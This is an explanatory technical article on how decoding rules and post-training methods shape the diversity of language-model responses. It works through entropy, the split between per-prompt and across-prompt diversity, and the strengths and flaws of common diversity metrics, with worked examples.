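# How decoding and fine-tuning shape the diversity of text from language models

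## How a language model produces text, and how it is fine-tuned

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. To produce a response, the software that runs the model picks one short piece of text according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. Most of these picks involve chance, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Researchers call the variety among these responses the diversity of the model's output. Diversity depends on the probabilities the model learned in training and on the decoding rule, the procedure used to pick each piece of text from those probabilities.

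It can be hard to tell whether decoding or training is responsible for repetitive answers. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world", leaving the thinking level and the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters each pick) at their defaults. The vast majority of the answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without the user's chat history. Either decoding or training could produce this result. A decoding rule that always takes the most likely option would print Valparaíso every time, even if the model gave it only a slight edge over hundreds of other cities. But if the model gave Valparaíso 95% of the probability, sampling according to the model's probabilities would also print it nearly every time. The paper gives no counts for this test and didn't run a base model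 (a model straight out of pretraining, before any fine-tuning) on the same prompt, so this observation alone can't show which is responsible.

### From scores to a whole response

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

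$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit would change nothing. The difference of 0.3 between "all" and "the" makes "all" about 1.35 times as likely. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a real vocabulary always has a long tail of odd tokens with tiny probabilities.

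These probabilities are the next-token distribution. To get from there to a whole response, multiply. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probabilities calculated this way for all possible responses to a prompt make up the output distribution.

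A researcher with access to the logits can calculate much of the probability distribution over responses when the response is a city name, but nobody can when it is a story. Even if a 200-token story were so predictable that every token had a probability of 0.9, that exact story would turn up less than once in a billion draws on average. GPT-5.5 complicates the calculation further because it can produce reasoning text before the answer. The probability of "Valparaíso" is then a sum over every reasoning text that could have led to that answer.

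### The model, the decoding rule and the sample

A decoding rule can change the model's token probabilities before a token is chosen. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) defines a large family of such rules as functions that take one probability distribution over tokens and return another. Sampling at temperature 1 with no further adjustment leaves the distribution unchanged, so it selects tokens from the actual model distribution (*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, 2025). Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution and temperatures above 1 flatten it, while truncation removes the less likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

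A model's output distribution differs from the distribution of responses it produces under a decoding rule. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) use $p_\theta$ for the model and $g$ for the model together with its generation procedure. They point out that in most situations nobody can calculate $g$ exactly. Researchers can sample from it, but the resulting handful of texts is distinct from both distributions.

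Suppose a model could name only four cities, each a single token, and gave Valparaíso a probability of 0.6, Nairobi 0.25, Osaka 0.1 and Quito 0.05. Greedy decoding would always return Valparaíso, and the other cities would never appear even though they hold 40% of the probability. At temperature 1, ten requests would all return Valparaíso only about 0.6% of the time, so that result would be decent evidence against these probabilities. But ten requests would miss Quito about 60% of the time, so its absence would be very weak evidence that the model never names it. A claim that a model only ever says X might therefore reflect the output distribution, the default decoding settings, or a sample that was too small.

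### Entropy and the effective number

To say how spread out a distribution is, researchers mostly use Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Each outcome contributes its probability times its surprise, $-\ln p_i$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The four cities contribute 0.306, 0.347, 0.230 and 0.150, for a total of about 1.03 nats.

Few people have a feel for nats, and exponentiating helps. The effective number, $e^H$, is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. For the four cities it is about 2.8. Four equally likely cities would give exactly 4, and a model that always named Valparaíso would give 1. (The textbook's four words come out at about 3.4.)

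Entropy adds up over the tokens of a response, so effective numbers multiply. A small change at each token can therefore make a large difference for whole responses. An effective number of 1.2 at each of 20 tokens gives about 38 effective responses, while 1.1 gives only about 7.

An effective number of 2.8 is high if there are four acceptable answers and very low if there are ten thousand. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore first measure validity, the share of the model's probability that falls on acceptable responses. They then compute the effective number among the acceptable responses alone and divide it by the total number of acceptable responses. The four-city model would score 0.70 if those four were the only cities in the world, and about 0.0003 if there were ten thousand. This calculation treats all acceptable responses as equally good, which seems right for a random city but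 much less so for a short story.

### What each kind of training does

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, largely from the web. At each position, a loss function compares the model's next-token distribution with the token that came next. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.82 when $p = 0.44$ and zero when $p = 1$. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not especially likely to answer questions. Any later training is called fine-tuning, or post-training.

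Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss but changes the training text to prompts paired with responses worth imitating. The classic example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations by hired labelers, and OpenAI made 16 training passes over it. Judged by loss on held-out examples, the models were overfitting after the first pass, but OpenAI's researchers continued because more passes improved both human ratings and scores from a reward model.

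That reward model belongs to the next technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a separate model learned to output a single number, the reward, that came out higher for the response people preferred. The SFT model then wrote responses to fresh prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted it towards responses with high reward. Left alone, this process can wander off into text that scores well and reads badly. To hold it back, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model:

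$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r$ the reward, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ itself produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used $\beta = 0.05$. With that value, the penalty for a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model is about 0.12 units of reward, which is small if rewards differ by whole units.

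Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the best solution to the RLHF objective has a known form. Turned around, this form expresses the reward of a response as $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two responses to one prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only pairs of responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

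$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

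Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task, the program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, regardless of the wording or the steps taken to reach the answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on post-training, lists this as a separate stage alongside SFT and preference tuning (the common name for RLHF and DPO), meant to improve a model on questions whose answers a program can check. When a model has gone through several of these stages, comparing it with its base model can't show which stage caused a difference.

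### Mode collapse, and why variety matters

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an earlier method for generating images. In this method, two networks train against each other. A generator produces images, such as handwritten digits, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator can do well by producing only convincing sevens, but its output then misses the other digits, which form other peaks, or modes, in the distribution of the real data.

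The term "mode collapse" is used more loosely for language models. Rafailov and colleagues write of collapse to "single high-reward answers", which the KL penalty is supposed to prevent. Kirk and colleagues use "mode collapse", in quotation marks, as another name for the whole question of output diversity. The analogy is also imperfect, because the generated digits could be compared with a collection of real ones, while an assistant's answers usually have no such collection to be compared with. The natural substitute is the set of acceptable responses. Mode collapse then means that the output distribution is concentrated on a few responses when many others would be acceptable. By this definition, always answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is not mode collapse, and neither is the repetition that greedy decoding produces from a model with a varied output distribution.

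A model can also collapse in this sense even when it can describe the correct distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work by Jang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models described the distribution correctly when prompted for it directly, but settled on one answer when prompted for a random draw.

Repetition matters little when one person asks one question once. It matters more when many people ask for a story, or when a developer uses a model to write training data for another model. Banayeeanzade and colleagues mention a dataset of stories generated by GPT-4 in which 59% begin with "Once upon a time". Repetition also makes it less useful to sample many answers to the same problem. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, twenty attempts have an 88% chance of including a success, but that chance is zero if all twenty are copies of one wrong attempt. Kirk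 and colleagues also list scientific research and red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a system misbehave, as uses where variety matters.

Contested questions are a harder case. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other only about 73% of the time on which response was better, so a model that always gives the majority's favourite leaves out what many people wanted. But variety is not always good here either. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of the population believes. A developer may well want a model to know about it, but would not want it asserted in half of the model's answers.

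## Diversity for one prompt and diversity across prompts

Mode collapse is a lack of diversity among a model's responses to a single prompt. People who say that a model's writing all sounds the same often mean that it repeats itself across prompts, for example by using the same turns of phrase in a wedding speech and a ghost story. A model can have either problem without the other, so researchers need to measure them separately.

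Kirk and colleagues defined both. Take $N$ prompts and draw $K$ responses to each from the model $\pi$. Let $O_i$ be the set of responses to prompt $x_i$, and let $D$ be any score that takes a set of texts and returns a number for how varied the set is. Per-prompt diversity (they call it per-input diversity) is the mean score of the $N$ sets:

$$\text{PerPrompt}_D(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i)$$

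Across-prompt diversity (their cross-input diversity) is the score of one set, which contains the first response to each prompt:

$$\text{AcrossPrompt}_D(\pi) = D\big(\{O_1[1],\, O_2[1],\, \dots,\, O_N[1]\}\big)$$

They used 500 prompts and 16 responses to each, so the per-prompt score rests on 8,000 responses and the across-prompt score on 500 of them. (Taking the first response is arbitrary. The draws are independent, so the ninth would do just as well.)

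They also sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, at temperature 1. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, likewise drew 16 responses per prompt, but at temperature 0.6 and with the least likely tokens removed. Their scores depend on both the model and the decoding rule, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores even where both papers use the same metric.

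### How entropy links the two

Kirk and colleagues describe per-prompt diversity as the diversity of $\pi(y \mid x)$ and across-prompt diversity as the diversity of $\pi(y)$. The second distribution is what comes out if someone picks a prompt at random and then draws one response to it:

$$p(y) = \sum_x p(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

Let $X$ be the randomly chosen prompt and $Y$ the response. If the score $D$ is entropy, per-prompt diversity is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, which is the entropy of the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Across-prompt diversity is $H(Y)$, the entropy of the whole mixture.

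The difference between them is the mutual information between prompt and response. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives the formula for a language model:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The ratio compares how likely a response is after this particular prompt with how likely it is after a prompt picked at random. If the prompt makes no difference, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. To get the link, split the logarithm. The average of $\log p(y \mid x)$ is $-H(Y \mid X)$, and the average of $-\log p(y)$ is $H(Y)$, so

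$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

The spread across prompts is the spread within each prompt plus how much the response depends on the prompt. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024) make the same split in *Conditional Vendi Score* to separate "model-induced" from "prompt-induced" variety.

Mutual information is never negative, so across-prompt entropy is never below per-prompt entropy. Mutual information also can't exceed the entropy of the prompts, which is $\log N$ for $N$ equally likely prompts, so across-prompt entropy is at most the per-prompt entropy plus $\log N$.

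### Three models and four prompts

Small examples are easier to work through with base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits. Four equally likely options then have an entropy of 2 bits.

Suppose each of four prompts asks for a city on a different continent: Africa, Asia, Europe or South America. Model A always answers Nairobi for Africa, Osaka for Asia, Lisbon for Europe and Quito for South America. Model B picks one of those four cities at random, with equal probability, whichever continent the prompt mentions. Model C answers Quito to every prompt.

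| | Per-prompt entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ | Dependence on the prompt $I(X;Y)$ | Across-prompt entropy $H(Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Model B | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Model C | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For Model A, the probability of Osaka is 1 after the Asia prompt and 1/4 after a random prompt. The ratio is 4, and its logarithm is 2 bits. The probability of Osaka for Model B is 1/4 in both cases, and the probability of Quito for Model C is 1 in both cases, so each ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

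Models A and C have the same per-prompt entropy, and models A and B have the same across-prompt entropy, so reporting only one of the two numbers would make two very different models look the same.

Model A answers every prompt correctly, but a user who asks for a second Asian city gets Osaka again. Many other cities would be acceptable, so Model A has collapsed on every one of these prompts, even though its across-prompt entropy is as high as Model B's. Repeating one answer per prompt would be right if the prompts had asked for the capitals of four countries. Model B gives a different city on most tries, but three quarters of its answers are on the wrong continent. Model C is wrong just as often and never varies its answer. Neither entropy takes validity into account, so good scores on both don't show that the answers are useful.

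Most people would want a fourth model here, D, which picks evenly from four cities on the right continent. It has 2 bits per prompt and 4 bits across prompts. *RAGEN-2* (2026) names the same four patterns in the reasoning text that models write while reinforcement learning trains them as agents. It calls D's pattern "diverse reasoning", A's "compressed reasoning", C's "low-entropy collapse" and B's "template collapse". The paper's main concern is template collapse, because developers often monitor training by watching entropy for a given input, which can stay high while the reasoning turns into varied boilerplate unrelated to the task.

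Across-prompt diversity can fall even when a model's answers depend on the prompt as much as before. If fine-tuning turned Model D into Model A, across-prompt entropy would drop from 4 bits to 2, but the dependence on the prompt would stay at 2 bits. The entire loss would happen within prompts, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model now gives similar answers whatever the prompt.

### Where the identity stops applying

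Researchers cannot calculate these entropies for responses as long as a story, so they use scores that compare wording or meaning. The identity $H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$ always holds for entropy, but it may not hold for other scores.

Some diversity scores don't behave like entropy. One that Kirk and colleagues use rises when responses contradict each other and falls when they imply each other. Its per-prompt value for one RLHF model was −1.54, but the entropy of a set of responses can't be negative. Other scores are limited by a maximum. On a count of distinct word sequences, an SFT version of OPT (an older 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta) scored 0.79 per prompt and 0.87 across prompts. The responses were summaries of different Reddit posts, so they presumably depended a lot on the prompt. If the scores were entropies, though, the small gap would suggest something close to Model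 B, whose responses barely depend on the prompt. Kirk and colleagues found similarly close scores for their main SFT model. They attribute this to sixteen responses to one prompt already coming near the maximum, which left little room for a higher score across prompts. The RLHF version of OPT scored 0.07 per prompt and 0.87 across prompts, which looks a lot like Model A.

One common score does have an identity of its own. Software turns each response into a vector of length 1 that represents its meaning, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses. Let $m_x$ be the average vector of the responses to prompt $x$, and $m$ the average over all prompts. Two independent responses to the same prompt have an expected similarity of $\|m_x\|^2$, and responses to two independently chosen prompts have an expected similarity of $\|m\|^2$. Subtracting one score from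 the other gives

$$\text{AcrossPrompt} - \text{PerPrompt} = \mathbb{E}_x\|m_x\|^2 - \|m\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\|m_x - m\|^2$$

The gap between the across-prompt and per-prompt scores is the variance of the prompts' average responses, and it corresponds to mutual information when diversity is measured by entropy. It matters for interpreting small falls in the across-prompt score, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that RLHF models favour certain content regardless of the input. For OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the across-prompt score fell from 0.73 after SFT to 0.68 after RLHF, while the per-prompt score fell from 0.48 to 0.15. Responses to different prompts became slightly more alike, but the gap grew from 0.25 to 0.53, so by this measure the responses came to depend more on the prompt.

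The two sets also differ in size, and for some scores that alone produces a gap. For example, a model that ignores the prompt and picks evenly from a billion responses has a true entropy of about 30 bits, both per prompt and across prompts. Sixteen draws will almost certainly all be different, so an estimate based on counting gives $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Five hundred draws will almost certainly all be different too, which gives an estimate of about 9 bits. This 5-bit difference looks like strong dependence on the prompt when there is none. Averages over pairs don't have this problem, because their expected value is the same for 16 responses as for 500.

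Some methods avoid drawing repeated responses to the same prompt. The Vendi score is a kind of effective number that treats similar items as partly the same. Jalali and colleagues split it into a conditional part and an information part, whose product is the full score. Their calculation needs only one response per prompt because it uses responses to similar prompts in place of repeated ones. It therefore depends on having similar prompts, and if no two prompts resemble each other, the conditional part is exactly 1 whatever the responses are. It can also need many samples. On a set of image captions, the basic version of the score still hadn't stabilized at 25,000.

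Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, use this conditional score to compare models with their training text, which usually contains only one continuation of a given passage. They took openings of three to five tokens and looked at the next two to four. For the OLMo model, the score was 339 for the training text and 297 for text sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. The training text also scored higher than the models' text for Pythia and GPT-Neo, which are families of base models, so some narrowing may come before any fine-tuning. These continuations are much shorter than whole responses, though. Wu and Farnia also point out that the conditional entropy behind this score, unlike Shannon's, is not the average of the entropies for individual prompts. A score of 297 therefore does not mean that the typical opening had 297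 different continuations.

### The choice of prompts

Across-prompt diversity depends on both the model and the list of prompts, so a researcher can change it a great deal by changing only the list. If Model A gave a different fixed answer to each of 500 prompts, its across-prompt entropy would be about 9 bits. With four prompts it is 2 bits, and with one prompt it is zero.

Jalali and colleagues demonstrated this effect with an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. They made sets of animal pictures with increasing numbers of species. In one version they named the species in the prompts, and in the other they wrote only "an animal". The ordinary Vendi score rose in both versions, but the conditional score rose clearly only when the species was left to the generator.

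Low across-prompt diversity can also be the right result. *RLCD* (2023), a paper on a preference-tuning method of that name, measured the share of distinct word sequences in a pool of responses. On prompts that tested for harmlessness, the method's 7-billion-parameter model scored below the other methods because it refused many requests in similar words. Those refusals were often correct. A model given 500 dangerous requests should respond much as Model C does.

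The prompts matter just as much for anecdotes. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) investigates why language models keep producing the same kind of story, and quotes an opening in which a man called Elias has kept a lighthouse for forty years. If Elias appears when people ask for a detective story or a comedy, the pattern is Model C's, but if he appears mainly when they ask for a story about a lonely man by the sea, it is closer to Model A's.

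Per-prompt diversity depends less on the choice of prompts, because adding a new prompt doesn't make the responses to the old ones more varied. But it is an average, so it still depends on which prompts are included. For one image generator, Jalali and colleagues found a conditional score of 83 on prompts about dogs and 21 on prompts about aeroplanes. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) draws on about 1.1 million poems from 16 publicly downloadable models. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and topics, but their variety approached that of human poets for especially rare or unusual prompts. The same models would therefore look much less diverse on a test of requests like "write a poem about love" than on a test of unusual ones.

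### Other things that people call diversity

Repetition within one text is different from similarity between texts. A model might use the word "whispered" in every paragraph of a story, but never write the same story twice. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which surveys the meanings of diversity in this field, notes that people who use models for creative writing want variety within responses as well as between them. Repetition within responses is easy to confuse with similarity between them because both reduce the count of distinct word sequences in a pool of responses.

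Variety across paraphrases is how much a model's answers differ between wordings of the same question. Suppose the four prompts had been four ways of saying "Name a random city". Model B's behaviour would now be correct, since the wording shouldn't affect the answer. Model A would have a separate fixed answer for each wording, so someone who tried each wording once would get four different cities and might well conclude that the model was varied. Small edits to a prompt do change the probabilities of responses. *Language Model Maps* reports systematic shifts from repeating the prompt or adding a phrase to encourage step-by-step reasoning. Any test that uses rewording to generate variety has to separate the effect of the wording from the variety among answers to a single wording.

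The entropy identity also applies to similarity between different models. When several models answer the same prompt, the entropy of their pooled answers is the average entropy within each model plus the dependence of the answer on which model gave it. If ten models each always name a different city as their favourite, each has zero entropy, but the pool has 3.3 bits. If all ten always name the same city, the pool has zero entropy too. A person who uses only one of these models can't tell the two situations apart, but they have very different consequences for a society in which millions of people use all ten. People's own writing can also converge when they work with a model, which *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* treats as a further level of homogenization.

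Karouzos and colleagues add a distinction between distributional diversity, which is the statistical spread of a set of responses, and representational diversity, which is whether the responses include different perspectives. A set of responses can have either one without the other. A model could answer a question about immigration with twenty different arguments that all support the same policy. Another model could give twenty nearly identical paragraphs that each set out the main positions fairly, and score close to zero for per-prompt diversity.

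## How the diversity of a set of texts is scored

The formulas for per-prompt and across-prompt diversity both use a score $D$ that turns a set of texts into a number, but they don't specify which score to use. Some scores count words and phrases, some compare meanings, and some sort the texts into groups and count the groups. Different scores can give completely different results for the same texts, so a claim that fine-tuning halved a model's diversity means little without the name of the score.

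### Counting words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The simplest score, distinct n-grams, pools all the responses and divides the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the total number, $T$:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{U}{T}$$

A score of 1 means no n-gram occurs twice in the set. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) averaged the score over $n$ from 1 to 5, which worked better than using any single $n$.

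The trouble with this ratio is that it falls as texts get longer, because common words keep coming back. A writer might use 400 different words in the first 1,000 and 1,800 in the first 10,000. The score drops from 0.40 to 0.18, although the writer hasn't become any more repetitive. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) is meant to correct for this. It divides $U$ by the number of different items that $T$ random draws from a vocabulary of size $V$ would be expected to give:

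$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

A given item has probability $(V-1)/V$ of not appearing in one draw, and $((V-1)/V)^T$ of not appearing in any of the $T$ draws. The expression in the large brackets is therefore the probability that the item appears at least once.

Kirk and colleagues chose EAD to remove the bias towards shorter outputs, but it seems to remove only a little of it. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is 995 for 1,000 draws and 9,516 for 10,000. The writer's scores become 0.40 and 0.19, which is very little improvement. The formula assumes that every item is equally likely, but real text repeats some words, such as "the", far more often than others.

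Self-BLEU measures overlap between responses. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it gives the share of a translation's n-grams that also occur in a human reference translation, combined over several values of $n$ and with a penalty for translations that are too short. Self-BLEU puts the model's other responses in the place of the reference:

$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{BLEU}\big(o_i,\ \text{the other responses}\big)$$

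Here $o_i$ is one of $K$ responses. A high value means low diversity, so some papers report 1 minus self-BLEU.

Neither kind of score can distinguish a paraphrase from a sentence with a new meaning. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, give two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a walk in the park. In one sentence of the first set, the couple leaves the dog behind. The second set repeats one idea in different word orders, with only the time of day changing. One minus self-BLEU is 0.49 for the first set and 0.59 for the second, so the paraphrases are scored as more diverse.

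### Comparing meanings

To compare meanings, researchers often use embedding distance, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the responses' vectors (their embeddings). The model that produces the vectors is an encoder. With $e_i$ for the vector of response $i$, the formula is

$$D_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

An embedding-based diversity score is 0 if all the responses have identical vectors and around 1 if the responses are unrelated. The encoder determines which responses count as similar. An essay for a tax and an essay against it share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so an encoder may well give them similar vectors.

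Natural language inference (NLI) is a way to catch that kind of difference. An NLI classifier takes two sentences and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, average over both orders of the pair to get $s_{ij}$, and compute

$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

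Responses that all entail each other score 0, unrelated ones score 1, and ones that all contradict each other score 2. Sixteen one-line answers that differ only in a number can therefore score higher than sixteen remarks on unrelated subjects. If a sailor drowns in one story and comes home in another, the classifier may also label the pair a contradiction, though the stories make no conflicting claims. Because NLI classifiers are trained on single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues pair the sentences of two responses by position. An extra sentence at the start of one response would misalign all of its pairs.

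The Vendi Score uses the same similarities as the embedding distance but combines them differently. Put the cosine similarities of all pairs into a $K \times K$ matrix and divide it by $K$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are then non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

If the responses fall into groups of identical texts, and the groups are unrelated, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the responses. The Vendi Score is then the same effective number as in the example of the four cities. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the score and embedding distance should agree because both use the same similarities, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

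The most direct method is to count the different answers. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, sorts responses into groups and counts the groups. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for computer programs. They run each program on the same test inputs, treat two programs as the same if all their outputs match, and divide the number of different working programs by the number sampled. Prose has no equally clear test for sameness. Someone has to decide when two stories count as the same, and story A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, even though A and C have little in common.

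### Sixteen responses

Suppose a model gives 16 responses to one prompt, and the distance between two responses is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. If the responses form two unrelated groups of 8 identical responses, then 8 × 8 = 64 of the 120 pairs span the two groups, and the mean distance is 64/120, or about 0.53. The two nonzero eigenvalues are each 1/2, so the Vendi Score is 2. If 15 responses are identical and one is unrelated to them, only 15 pairs differ and the mean distance is 0.125. The nonzero eigenvalues are then 15/16 and 1/16, which gives a Vendi Score of about 1.26.

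| 16 responses | Mean distance | Vendi Score | Number of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 identical, one outlier | 0.125 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Two groups of 8 | 0.53 | 2 | 2 |
| Four groups of 4 | 0.80 | 4 | 4 |
| Every pair at distance 0.5 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 1 or 16 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The number of groups is the same whether the texts split evenly in two or a single text differs from the rest. Mean distance clearly separates these two cases, but it increases less when there are already several groups. Going from one group to two adds 0.53, while going from four to sixteen adds only 0.20.

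A version of the Vendi Score has a setting, called its order, that gives rare responses less weight as it increases. For the set with one outlier, the score is 1.48 at order 0.5, 1.26 at the usual order of 1, and 1.07 at infinite order, where only the largest eigenvalue counts.

In the fifth row, all the responses are moderately and equally similar to each other. The mean distance is slightly lower than for two groups of 8, but the Vendi Score is more than three times as high. The count is 1 or 16, depending on whether a distance of 0.5 is enough to make two answers different. Real stories are probably closer to this row than to the rows with clear-cut groups. Karouzos and colleagues describe the Vendi Score as an effective number of modes, and report a score of 2.6 for stories by one fine-tuned model, with a mean distance of 0.20. Sixteen separate stories, each at a distance of 0.20 from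 all the others, would score about 2.7, so a score of 2.6 doesn't necessarily mean that the model kept repeating two or three plots.

### How wording and meaning can move in opposite directions

The model with that score is the "Think" version of Olmo 3, an openly released family of models. Karouzos and colleagues compared it with its base model on creative-writing prompts and found that the effect of fine-tuning on diversity depended on the score. EAD more than tripled, from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the fine-tuned one, while embedding distance fell by nearly two thirds, from 0.54 to 0.20. NLI diversity barely changed, from 1.16 to 1.12.

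Karouzos and colleagues explain this by saying that fine-tuned models express the same content in varied wording. That accounts for a high EAD alongside a low embedding distance, but not for why the base model's EAD was so low when its stories differed so much in meaning. Repetition within each story would explain that. For example, a model that gets stuck in loops might write two very short stories, "the rain fell and the rain fell and the rain fell" and "the king died and the king died and the king died". They are about different things, but they contain only 6 different words out of 22, so distinct-1 is 0.27. In contrast, "An old sailor misses his wife" and "The retired seaman longs for a lost spouse" mean nearly the same thing, but all 14 words are different, so distinct-1 is 1.

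The looping explanation is a conjecture, because Karouzos and colleagues don't report repetition within single stories, but one of their checks fits it. They sampled the base model at temperature 0.6, and low temperatures encourage loops. At temperature 1, with a different truncation setting, its EAD rose by half, to 0.36, while its embedding distance rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. That EAD is still far below 0.80, so sampling settings can't fully explain the low score.

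Shypula and colleagues found the same split with other models and another measure of meaning. On 100 creative-writing prompts, fine-tuned models from the Llama and Tülu families scored higher than their base models on EAD, but lower when GPT-4.1 mini rated how much pairs of stories differed in concept and theme. But on their open-ended programming tasks, both lexical and embedding-based diversity were lower after fine-tuning. For Olmo 3 Think, both scores also fell on grade-school mathematics problems, EAD from 0.45 to 0.32 and embedding distance from 0.17 to 0.05.

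### Checks against human judgement

Whether the wording or the meaning should count depends on the purpose, but researchers can test whether a score measures what its users think it measures. Tevet and Berant did this by deliberately varying one aspect of diversity and checking which scores changed with it. In their first test, they varied the temperature of older language models such as GPT-2. In the second, they asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible, then pick one and rephrase it five times. The rephrasings vary only in wording, while the original responses also vary in content. Other crowdworkers rated the diversity of the sets from 1 to 5.

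The rank correlations for one of their tasks, completing a three-word opening, were as follows:

| Score | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with content diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Content diversity had only two levels here, so even a score that separated them perfectly, with no ties, would reach only about 0.87. Human ratings came fairly close. Across all three tasks, distinct n-grams scored between 0.33 and 0.57, and embedding distance between 0.59 and 0.77. Distinct n-grams tracked temperature better than human ratings did, which Tevet and Berant take as a sign that temperature mostly changes the form of a text rather than its content.

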